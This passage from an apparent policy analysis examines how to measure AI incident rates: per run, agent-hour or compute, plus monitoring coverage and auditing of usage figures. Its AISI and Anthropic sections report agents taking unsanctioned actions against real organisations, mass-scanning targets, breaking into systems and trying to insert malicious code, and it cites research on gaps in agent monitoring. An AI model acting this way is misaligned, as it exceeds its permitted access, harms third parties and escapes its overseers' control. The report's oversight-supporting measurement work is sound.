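| Agent-hours | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200 per million | 100 per million |
| Tool calls | 5 million | 20 million | 2 per million | 0.5 per million |
| Outside actions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 per million | 100 per million |

B looks 100 times worse per run, twice as safe per agent-hour, four times as safe per tool call and no different per outside action.

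Runs are easy to count and to match to incidents, since an analyst can usually identify the run in which an incident began. But a run can last three minutes or thirty hours, and a developer can split one long job into fifty short runs by restarting the agent.

The number of tool calls does not depend on the model's speed. However, most calls are harmless, and the number depends on how the developer designed the tools. One agent may need ten calls to edit ten files, while another edits all ten with a single command.

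Outside actions are the exposure measure closest to the harm, but a developer can count them only if it knows they are happening. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises that the company believed had no internet access. A log based on that belief would have shown no outside actions, so calculating the incident rate would have meant dividing by zero.

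A misbehaving agent can also inflate this denominator. In one of the exercises, a model indiscriminately scanned roughly 9,000 targets online before it broke into a company's system. If each scan counted as an outside action, that run would add about 9,000 to the denominator and lower the developer's rate. Agent-hours and runs are much less vulnerable to this problem.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

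The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published one of the few incident counts with a denominator. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. So 8.2 percent of runs included at least one such action, and there were about 16 actions per 100 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the attempts caused real-world harm.

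| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The overall figure depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven equally often, and the share of runs in which each model misbehaved had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 3.4 percent.

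The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol is also less certain than it looks. Chance would produce a gap this large about 2 percent of the time if the two models were equally prone to such behaviour and the runs were independent, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity and were not separate incidents. An analyst who counted connected chains of events would record only a few chains.

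These percentages describe AISI's test conditions, not ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, a combination the public does not get. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible within the intended limits. AISI also had not specifically told the agents not to use the open internet or manipulate people. Applying the 8.2 percent rate to a million everyday coding runs would predict 82,000 with unsanctioned actions, but AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

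The incident report doesn't give the length of the runs, so an analyst can't convert the result to agent-hours.

### How many runs Anthropic searched

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 30 July it had found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in every 23,500 reviewed. Four of those six runs attacked the same organisation, so Anthropic counted them as one incident.

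That is roughly 1,900 times lower than the share in AISI's tests, even though Mythos 5 accounted for most of AISI's cases and one of Anthropic's. Differences in the tests probably explain much of the gap. Every AISI run had internet access, while Anthropic's total covers runs in which internet access was possible. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, whereas in all three of Anthropic's incidents a model gained unauthorised access to a real system.

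The July search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August and which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of subagents. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

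Seven affected runs among 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. This rate is about 3,000 times lower than the one from the July search because Anthropic added a huge number of transcripts in which an incident was much less likely or, without any route to the internet, close to impossible, not because the models became that much safer. The smaller July total is the better denominator for this kind of incident, although it should also include the runs that the July search missed.

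Finding all four incidents again is only limited evidence of how well the search works. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it ran the wider search, which made them easier to find than an unfamiliar incident would be.

The seven runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, or between 70 and 238 agent-hours in total. Calculating a rate per agent-hour also requires the length of all the other runs. If the 141,006 runs in the July review averaged one hour, the six affected runs would give a rate of about 43 per million agent-hours. If they averaged ten hours, the rate would be about 4.

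### What agent-hours add

The main argument for agent-hours is that they cover a developer's internal use. The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's four incidents all began in testing, where there were no customers to count.

Internal use is also growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June, coding agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Exposure relative to human work had therefore more than tripled in a few months.

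The ratio is 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, but OpenAI doesn't give the total agent-hours or the number of people. A research organisation with 1,000 people at work would generate 24,800 agent-hours a day, and one with 2,000 would generate twice that. The ratio covers most of the researchers' use of coding agents. It probably leaves out agents running inside training and evaluation, which is where the Hugging Face intrusion began.

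Agent-hours also give long runs more weight, which may be justified. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks. The company paused internal access to the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. OpenAI explained that such models' persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

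A run's risk may even grow faster than its length. If agents tend to break rules only after ten hours of failed attempts, 20,000 one-hour runs would cause no incidents of this kind, while 1,000 twenty-hour runs could cause several, although both total 20,000 agent-hours. Anthropic's affected runs were all long, which fits this explanation, but an agent that goes outside its task may also run longer because it finds more to do. Publishing the number of runs and incidents in each of several length bands would help analysts tell whether long runs are riskier per hour.

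The length of time an agent works without human involvement matters as well. Ten agent-hours with a person checking every hour offer less opportunity for loss of control than ten agent-hours without any checks. According to OpenAI, over the preceding six months, more than half of its researchers' successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. These hours estimate how long a person would need, so they can't be added up as agent-hours, but the finding does show that people were still steering many of the longer tasks.

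### Why one hour is riskier than another

The case against a single total is that the risk per agent-hour varies enormously, partly because agents have different permissions. An agent correcting spelling in a sealed environment can do little harm in an hour, while one with passwords to a power company's control system could do a great deal.

Safeguards also affect how likely an incident is in each agent-hour. When Anthropic tested its protections on its first three incidents, it found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. An hour with those filters running is therefore much less likely to produce this kind of incident than an hour without them.

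The task can affect the incident rate as much as the model does. Anthropic built simulations that recreated parts of its incidents, including one that could not be solved within the permitted limits. In one of these simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent of runs in AISI's tests. Two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time. A developer that gives its agents more impossible tasks will probably have more incidents per agent-hour, whichever model it uses.

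These differences can reverse a ranking. In the following example, two developers each run agents for a million hours. Some agents are sandboxed (run in an environment cut off from outside systems), and the others are connected to the internet.

| | A's agent-hours | A's incidents | A's rate per million | B's agent-hours | B's incidents | B's rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | 900,000 | 9 | 10 | 200,000 | 1 | 5 |
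| Connected | 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 800,000 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 19 | 19 | 1,000,000 | 65 | 65 |

B has the lower incident rate in both settings, but its overall rate is more than three times A's because its agents spend most of their time connected. If both developers had split their hours evenly between the two settings and kept the same rates, A would have had 55 incidents per million agent-hours and B 42.5.

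### Reporting by setting

Developers should therefore report agent-hours, runs and incidents separately for each setting. Three distinctions capture much of the variation: whether the use is internal or external, whether the agent is sandboxed or connected, and whether the developer monitors it. Together they make eight settings. More detailed categories for permissions and tasks would be more accurate, but most would contain no incidents, which would leave their rates uncertain. For example, zero incidents in 100,000 agent-hours is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate as high as 30 per million agent-hours.

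Outside testing needs its own rule for who reports the hours, because otherwise a developer and its tester might both count them, or neither might. AISI ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on its own systems, and a partner company built the exercises in which Anthropic's incidents happened. The simplest rule is that whoever starts a run reports it and names the model's developer.

For deception incidents under SB 53, developers should also leave out hours spent in the evaluations that the law exempts.

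#### Sandboxed or connected

Developers should classify a run by the access the agent actually had. Anthropic's exercises belonged in the connected category, even though the company had told Claude that it had no internet access. A developer that discovers such a mistake needs to reclassify every run with the same fault, including those in which nothing went wrong. If it reclassified only the runs that led to incidents, the incident rate for connected agents would be far too high.

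When an agent escapes from a working sandbox, the incident belongs in the sandboxed category because the agent started in a sealed environment. Counting it there helps measure how often containment fails. Moving such incidents to the connected category would leave the sandboxed category with no containment failures by definition.

#### Monitored or not

Developers notice fewer incidents where they do not monitor, so unmonitored agents can appear safer than monitored ones. Suppose a developer has 800,000 monitored agent-hours and 200,000 unmonitored ones, with 10 incidents per million agent-hours in both. If it notices three quarters of the incidents in monitored hours and none in unmonitored hours, it will record six incidents, all from monitored hours. An analyst who saw only the reported rates might conclude that monitoring made agents more dangerous.

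Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, examined OpenAI's system as it stood on and before 21 July. According to Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, they estimated that 75 to 94 percent of agentic traffic from the company's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and 99.2 percent for internal Codex agents. The ineligible share for the strongest models was therefore between 6 and 25 percent, a fourfold range. These estimates are for traffic, so the share of agent-hours could be different.

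OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its monitoring had not covered all runs that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that use tools and involve models at least as capable as Sol. For its more capable Astra model, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

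This change should increase the share of incidents that OpenAI notices, so an analyst comparing its incident counts from before and after it needs the agent-hours in each monitoring category. Reviewing a random sample of old, unmonitored runs with the new system would show roughly how many incidents the earlier counts left out.

Voluntary disclosures do not solve this problem. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared in September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Dividing the number of reports by the company's agent-hours would give only the rate at which it published examples.

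## Deployed compute

Deployed compute is the computing capacity a developer uses to run finished or candidate models, rather than train them. Every query, token and agent run uses computing hardware, even when nobody logs it. Deployed compute measures customer conversations and the developer's internal agent runs in the same unit, and it doesn't depend on how the developer counts users, messages or tokens.

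Deployed compute includes internal use, which is its main advantage over measures based on customers. SB 53 uses "deploy" more narrowly, to mean making a model available to a third party.

### Operations, chip-hours and power

Analysts measure compute in several units:

- An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.
- A chip-hour is one chip for one hour.
- Power, in megawatts or gigawatts, is the electricity the equipment draws at its peak.

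Chips differ, so when the research organisation Epoch AI estimates developers' capacity, it converts them all to equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 7 × 10^18 per hour.

Power capacity is a rougher measure of compute because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt supports about 690 H100-equivalents with H100s and about 1,210 with Nvidia's newer GB200s. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its estimated computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold.

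The choice of unit also changes comparisons between companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. At the end of the year it had about 68 percent as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI and, if OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity is right, about 74 percent as much power capacity. If each company had the same number of incidents, Anthropic's rate would be about 2.4 times OpenAI's by spending, 1.5 times by H100-equivalents and 1.4 times by power.

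### Research and service

A developer uses its chips to train models, run them internally and run them for customers. Deployed compute excludes only training, but training can include running the model. In reinforcement learning, the model can act while it attempts tasks, so the denominator should include the compute for those attempts but not the compute for adjusting the model's weights afterwards.

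Published estimates instead separate compute used for research and development from compute used to serve customers. The capacity figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Capacity at end of 2025, H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Research and service |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | About half each |
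| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Very roughly 1 million for research |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Most spending on research and training |

The research half of OpenAI's compute covers both running and training models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 only about a tenth of the company's $5 billion of research compute went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material that models produce), and that work included both running and training models. If the proportions were similar in 2025, between 50 and 95 percent of OpenAI's compute could have been deployed compute.

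These estimates are also becoming outdated. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. The split between research and service may also have changed.

### Why the training threshold is not exposure

California's SB 53 also uses compute, but its threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the compute used to develop one model. As enacted, the law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. This total determines whether the law applies to the model, and it doesn't rise when more people use the model.

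At full rated speed, 10^26 operations would take about 14 million H100-hours. OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 could perform them in about eight hours. Real training is slower, but a developer could still cross the 10^26 threshold early in a year and then run the model on a million chips for the rest of the year.

Suppose developer A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and serves 500 million people, while developer B trains one with 8 × 10^26 and uses it only for a few internal tests. Dividing incidents by training compute would treat B as having four times A's exposure. It would also distort trends. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so if the number of incidents stayed constant, the calculated rate would fall by 80 percent a year.

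### From chips to use

An analyst can estimate deployed compute by multiplying four factors:

**deployed compute = number of chips × hours × share of capacity used × share given to running models**

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from satellite images and from power and chip records, but the last two factors depend on what happens inside the data centre. In this invented example, a developer has exactly one million chips for a year (8,760 hours) and has ten incidents.

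| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity used | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share given to running models | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Deployed compute, billion chip-hours | 1.05 | 2.63 | 4.91 |
| Incidents per billion chip-hours | 9.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The highest rate is 4.7 times the lowest, even though the analyst knows the number of chips and incidents exactly. The two factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. If each range is a 90 percent interval and the errors are independent, the interval for their product spans a factor of about 3. An uncertainty of 20 percent either way in the number of chips widens it only to about 3.2, so a better chip count would barely improve the estimate.

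Epoch AI's calculation for Google shows the same widening with real figures. Google owned an estimated 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The interval for that estimate, 4.25 to 5.85 million, spans a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI multiplied the estimate by the share of chips in operation (55 to 88 percent) and the share allocated to DeepMind (32 to 67 percent). The resulting interval for DeepMind's capacity spans a factor of 2.5, before accounting for how busy the chips were or how much of their work was training.

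As with user counts, the number of chips should be an average for the year. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady percentage rate through 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Using the year-end figure instead would nearly halve the company's incident rate.

The share of capacity in use may also change over time. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If developers respond by using more of their chips' capacity, exposure will grow faster than the number of chips.

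### Efficiency changes what a chip-hour means

Even an exact figure for deployed compute could correspond to different amounts of activity at different times. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If developers need less compute for the same result, each chip-hour can produce more answers or agent work, which creates more opportunities for incidents.

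However, cost and compute do not fall at the same rate. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, since AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year. Dividing the 13-fold annual fall in cost by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 8.7, which reflects changes in profit margins as well as more efficient models and software. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. The compute needed for a given score may therefore be falling by less than 8.7-fold a year.

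Suppose a developer uses a billion chip-hours in each of two years but completes four times as many tasks in the second because its models have become more efficient. If the models are equally safe per task, 10 incidents in the first year become 40 in the second, and the rate per chip-hour quadruples. A competitor that made no efficiency gains and completed the original number of tasks would still have 10 incidents and look four times as safe.

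An analyst can't correct for this by applying one annual factor to every developer. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall about 75-fold a year when a performance level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The decline also varies by subject. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. These figures are for a fixed task, but customers may respond to lower costs by giving models longer and harder work.

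The number of agent-hours a chip-hour supports depends on the choice of model as well as its age. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. The same chip-hours could therefore represent at least ten times as many agent-hours at a developer running cheaper models as at one running the most capable models.

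#### Different chips

Converting every chip to H100-equivalents doesn't remove the differences between chips, because the conversion uses rated speed, which covers only arithmetic. Processing a prompt depends mainly on arithmetic, while producing output depends mainly on how quickly the chip can move data from memory. *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, a test of two Nvidia systems by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, found that the newer system processed up to 2.83 times as much as the older one, although it was rated only about 1.5 times as powerful.

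In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic performance. Li applies this measure to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, where capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If incidents grew in line with the capacity to run agents, the rate per H100-equivalent hour would rise by 77 percent with no change in safety.

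### Video, advertising and shared clouds

Some of a developer's compute may have little to do with the incidents being counted. Suppose A and B each use 60 million chip-hours to run text models and agents, and each has six incidents, all from those systems. A also uses 40 million chip-hours to generate video and images. A then has 0.06 incidents per million chip-hours and B has 0.1, so B looks 67 percent worse even though both developers' text models and agents have the same incident rate. Epoch AI's estimates don't solve this problem because they have no definition that separates frontier AI from video and image generation.

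Google and Meta also use their chips to select advertisements and recommend content. Epoch AI notes that it is unclear whether even half of the two companies' compute goes to their frontier labs. Dividing Meta's incidents by all of its chips could therefore understate its incident rate by more than half.

Counting chips by owner can assign them to the wrong developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Google rents some of its own to Anthropic. Those chips should count toward Anthropic's total and not Google's, because counting them in both would lower both companies' incident rates.

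Cloud companies also sell access to developers' models through their own services. Epoch AI includes the compute used by these services in its figure for Anthropic, where it was roughly 10 percent of the total in 2025, but probably not in its figure for OpenAI. Adding the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25 percent. SB 53's reporting requirement has no exception for models running on another company's computers. If OpenAI's incident count included incidents on Microsoft's service but the compute figure left that service out, OpenAI's incident rate could be up to about 25 percent too high.

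These errors are too large, and differ too much between firms, for deployed compute to be a good basis for ranking developers. It is more useful for comparisons within one company over a few months, when the company's chips, models and mix of work change little. It can also reveal gaps in other figures. If a developer's internal compute doubled while its reported agent-hours stayed flat, a regulator would have reason to ask what the additional compute was used for.

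### Counting opportunities for weight theft

Opportunities for weight theft depend on how many copies of the weights exist, where the developer keeps them and who can access them, more than on queries, tokens, active users, agent-hours, API customers or deployed compute. Serving more customers may require more copies, but a thousand servers behind the same controls in one data centre may give thieves fewer ways in than ten servers spread across five cloud companies.

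A regulator could ask developers to count:

- complete copies of the weights, including backups
- locations, meaning data centres or cloud accounts that manage their security separately
- people and automated accounts, including agents, that can read or export the weights

Suppose developer A uses 4 billion chip-hours a year, keeps its weights in four locations and gives 50 accounts access to them. Developer B uses 1 billion chip-hours, but has 20 locations and 500 accounts. A's exposure is four times B's when measured by compute, but B's is five times A's when measured by locations and ten times A's when measured by accounts.

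None of these counts makes a good denominator by itself, because reducing them is one way to prevent theft. If company B cut its accounts from 500 to 50 and this halved its expected number of thefts, its rate per account would rise fivefold, so tightening access would make it look worse.

A better denominator is the model-year, meaning one frontier model, released or not, whose weights a developer keeps secret for one year. B's rate per model-year would correctly halve when B tightened access. Copies, locations and accounts would appear alongside the rate to help explain why one developer was more vulnerable than another.

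The numerator should count thefts whether or not anyone is hurt, because SB 53's requirement of death or injury would leave almost every developer with a count of zero. Even with the broader count, thefts may be too rare to support a ranking. A regulator could also record near misses, such as when an intruder reaches the system storing the weights but doesn't copy them.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't require any of these counts, and developers may redact details to protect their cybersecurity. A regulator should collect the counts confidentially, because publishing where the weights are and how many people can reach them would help a thief choose a target.

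## Which figures someone else can check

A developer that overstates its exposure makes its incident rate look lower, so an analyst needs a way to check any usage figure the developer supplies. Journalists and academics usually rely on public evidence. Auditors and regulators can sometimes also see the developer's own records, which makes some measures much easier to check but helps little with others.

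### Checks that need no help from the developer

#### User counts under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires search engines to publish their average monthly active recipients in the EU at least once every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A person counts as an active recipient if they submit a query and see the results.

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives about 185.6 million average monthly recipients of ChatGPT search for the six months to 30 September 2026. Euronews (2025) reported 120.4 million a year earlier, so the figure grew by 54 percent. OpenAI's worldwide count of weekly users grew by about half over nearly the same period. The similar growth makes both figures more plausible, but both come from OpenAI, so a mistake in how it identifies users could affect them equally.

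The EU figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search feature. If they make up 70 percent of ChatGPT's EU users, the total is about 265 million, and an incident rate based on the search figure would be 43 percent too high. OpenAI states that it calculated the average only to comply with the DSA and that nobody should use it for other purposes.

The count has legal consequences. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include independent audits and data access for approved researchers who study systemic risks (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means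 for OpenAI and the EU*).

It is unclear how far these duties extend to conversations that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may qualify as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. If the Commission agrees, researchers would have a stronger case for requesting data on all of ChatGPT's EU users.

Anthropic reports only that its average number of monthly EU users for the six months to 31 October 2025 fell "well below the 45 million threshold". This upper limit on users gives only a lower limit on the incident rate. If Anthropic had nine incidents among its EU users, its rate would be more than 0.2 per million monthly users, and with 5 million users it would be 1.8. The statement also covers Anthropic's online services in general, so even an exact figure would not be comparable with OpenAI's.

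#### Securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the public must file reports with securities regulators, and they have a reason to be careful because they can face lawsuits or penalties for materially false statements. Social Media Today reported that X had repeatedly claimed 600 million monthly users, but a 2026 share-sale filing by SpaceX, which owns X and the AI developer xAI, put the number at about 550 million. An incident rate based on the earlier claim would have been about 8 percent too low. The filing also lists about 117 million monthly users for xAI's Grok chatbot.

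Auditors who check a company's financial statements do not normally check its user counts. They also do not audit figures that executives announce in earnings calls, such as Alphabet's totals for Gemini users and tokens.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is preliminary and states that its contents may change. Strauss and O'Reilly report that the accounts for 2025 are audited but those for the first nine months of 2026 are not. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000. Sacra, an investment research firm, adds in its profile *Anthropic* that these customers supplied 74 percent of revenue over twelve months and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

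The filing gives no token volumes, and an analyst can't calculate them from revenue. Sacra puts Anthropic's usage-based revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $26.3 billion. The prices it lists run from $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5 to $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1. The revenue would represent about 13,150 trillion tokens if customers had bought only the cheapest tokens, or 526 trillion if they had bought only the most expensive. The analyst doesn't know the actual mix, which would narrow this 25-fold range, and discounts for reused input add further uncertainty.

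Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* that the company filed in June. Outsiders can't check usage figures against the filing while it remains confidential.

#### Panels and surveys

A web-traffic panel records which sites or apps a group of volunteers visits, and the company running it scales the results up to the whole population. If 3 percent of a 10,000-person panel uses a service, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, or 11 percent of the estimate. The larger risk is that volunteers differ from other people (for example, they may use more technology), and a bigger panel doesn't fix that. Panels also tend to miss work devices, and they can't record requests that one company's software sends to another's.

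Asking people in a population survey whether they used a service works better for large services than for small ones. If 40 percent of 2,000 surveyed adults say they used a service, the margin of error is about 5 percent of that estimate. If only 1 percent say so, the estimate is based on 20 people, and the true share could be from 0.6 to 1.5 percent.

Surveys can show what traffic data can't, such as whether two accounts belong to one person or whether a teenager gave a false age. But people forget what they used, and they may not know which developer's model runs inside a bank's app or a search engine. Many surveys also leave out children, so those surveys would be a poor source for the number of teenagers who confide in chatbots.

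A regulator can check a developer's user count against both a survey and a panel. If the developer reported 60 million weekly users in a country where the survey found 40 million and the panel found 45 million, sampling error alone would not explain the gap. The developer might be counting accounts or browsers as people.

#### Invoices and model routers

A customer's invoice shows how much of a service it bought, often in tokens. Invoices are good evidence because customers have a reason to dispute inflated bills. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so their invoices would cover about a quarter of its sales in that period. Their share of its tokens could be larger or smaller, depending on the prices they paid. Invoices leave out free users and the developer's own use.

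Model routers, which pass customers' requests to models from many developers, offer a wider but less representative view. One router, OpenRouter, publishes rankings by tokens processed. In the week ending 18 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to Sacra.

OpenRouter cautions that token volume is not the same as requests, users or spending. Its traffic is also a self-selected sample, because companies that send all their requests directly to one developer have less need for a router. The data can show that a model's use is rising quickly among OpenRouter's customers, but not whether OpenAI handles more traffic than Anthropic overall, because they exclude large customers with direct contracts.

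#### Estimating compute from outside

Computing hardware leaves more public traces than conversations do. Epoch AI combines several kinds of evidence, including company disclosures, to estimate how many chips each developer uses.

| Evidence | What it measures | Main source of error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chips that a manufacturer shipped | The average price and mix of chips | Who uses the chips, and whether they are running |
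| Power permits | The electricity a site may use or generate | Projects that are delayed or only partly built | The type of chip, and sites that need no new permit |
| Satellite images | Buildings, power equipment and cooling units | Spare cooling capacity and old images | The equipment inside, and who rents it |

An analyst can estimate chip sales by dividing a manufacturer's revenue by the average price of a chip. Revenue of $60 billion would mean 2 million chips sold at $30,000 each, or 1.5 million at $40,000. Estimates of computing capacity from a power permit are similarly uncertain, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

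Satellite images help show whether a permitted site exists yet. Cooling equipment is particularly useful because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the site has to remove. An analyst can count the cooling units, estimate how much heat they can remove, and convert that into the largest number of chips the site could run. This estimate is more credible if the permit implies a similar number.

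Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for capacity at the end of 2025 span a factor of about 1.8 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Anthropic and 2.5 for Google DeepMind. A comparison of two developers combines the uncertainty in both estimates. If the errors are independent, OpenAI's capacity was probably between 0.9 and 2.2 times Anthropic's, so the data don't quite establish which company had more. The intervals reflect only uncertainty about the number of chips, not about how the developers used them.

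Financial filings do not yet fill that gap. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much of its contracted computing capacity has arrived or is in use. The company usually signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, so their value would overstate its present capacity.

Spending on compute is also a poor substitute. Anthropic's compute costs rose by 77 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but they included $5 billion of short-term capacity priced well above its long-term contracts, so the amount of computing it bought probably grew by less. Anthropic is also moving from buying cloud services to leasing equipment, which spreads costs differently over time, so its reported spending could change even if its use of chips did not.

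### Checks that use the developer's records

An auditor who can see a developer's records can compare its usage log with customers' invoices, bank payments and a cloud company's bills, which different people produced for different reasons. It is easy to alter the log alone but much harder to alter all four records so that they still agree.

For token counts, an audit could work as follows:

1. **Set the scope.** The auditor fixes the period and lists every model, product and cloud service through which people or software used the developer's models.
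2. **Add up the usage log.** The auditor totals the tokens for each account, separating input, cached input and output.
3. **Compare the log with billing.** For each paying customer, the tokens in the log multiplied by the contract price should match the invoice.
4. **Compare billing with money received.** Invoices should match payments into the developer's bank account and the revenue in its audited accounts.
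5. **Compare the log with cloud invoices.** The developer must have had enough computing capacity to process the tokens it claims.
6. **Test a random sample.** The auditor traces individual log entries to customers, recounts their tokens and checks that they involved the stated model.

Suppose a developer reports 1,200 trillion tokens for a quarter. The auditor sorts them by the evidence available.

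| Type of use | Tokens, trillions | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Direct API customers | 600 | Customers' invoices and payments |
| Sales through cloud companies | 300 | The cloud companies' sales records |
| Subscribers and free users | 200 | Payments show that subscribers exist, not how much they used |
| Internal use | 60 | None |
| Unexplained | 40 | None |
| Total | 1,200 | |

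Outside evidence directly supports 900 trillion tokens, or 75 percent of the total. If the unexplained 40 trillion never existed, the true incident rate is 3.4 percent higher than the reported one, a difference that would rarely matter. The error would be larger if free use were half the stated amount, so the auditor should spend more time on free use than on invoices that already match.

The cloud invoices put an upper limit on the developer's token count. If they show that the developer used 2 billion chip-hours, and a test on the same chips finds that its models can process at most 1 million tokens per chip-hour, the developer can't have processed more than 2,000 trillion tokens. Its claim of 1,200 trillion is therefore possible, but a claim of 2,500 trillion would be false. This check catches only large exaggerations because chips spend some of their time idle or training models.

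Public figures sometimes allow a similar test. Sacra reports that the roughly 950 Claude agents in Anthropic's search of DNA databases consumed 210 million tokens over 21 hours. If all the agents worked the whole time, they ran for about 19,950 agent-hours and averaged about three tokens per second each. A model that wrote 50 tokens per second would produce 210 million tokens in under 6 percent of that time. The agents may have spent most of their time waiting for other software, or fewer of them may have run at once. An auditor would want to know which before accepting the agent-hours total.

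#### Sampling the log

An auditor who can't inspect billions of entries can use a random sample to estimate the share that are false. If a sample of 1,000 entries contains no false ones, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of all entries are false. If it contains 20, the share is likely between 1.2 and 3.1 percent.

Those percentages apply to entries, but a few agent tasks can account for most of the tokens. The auditor should therefore make each entry's chance of selection proportional to its tokens. Otherwise, a sample of 1,000 might consist almost entirely of short questions and miss one invented agent run that added more tokens than all those questions combined.

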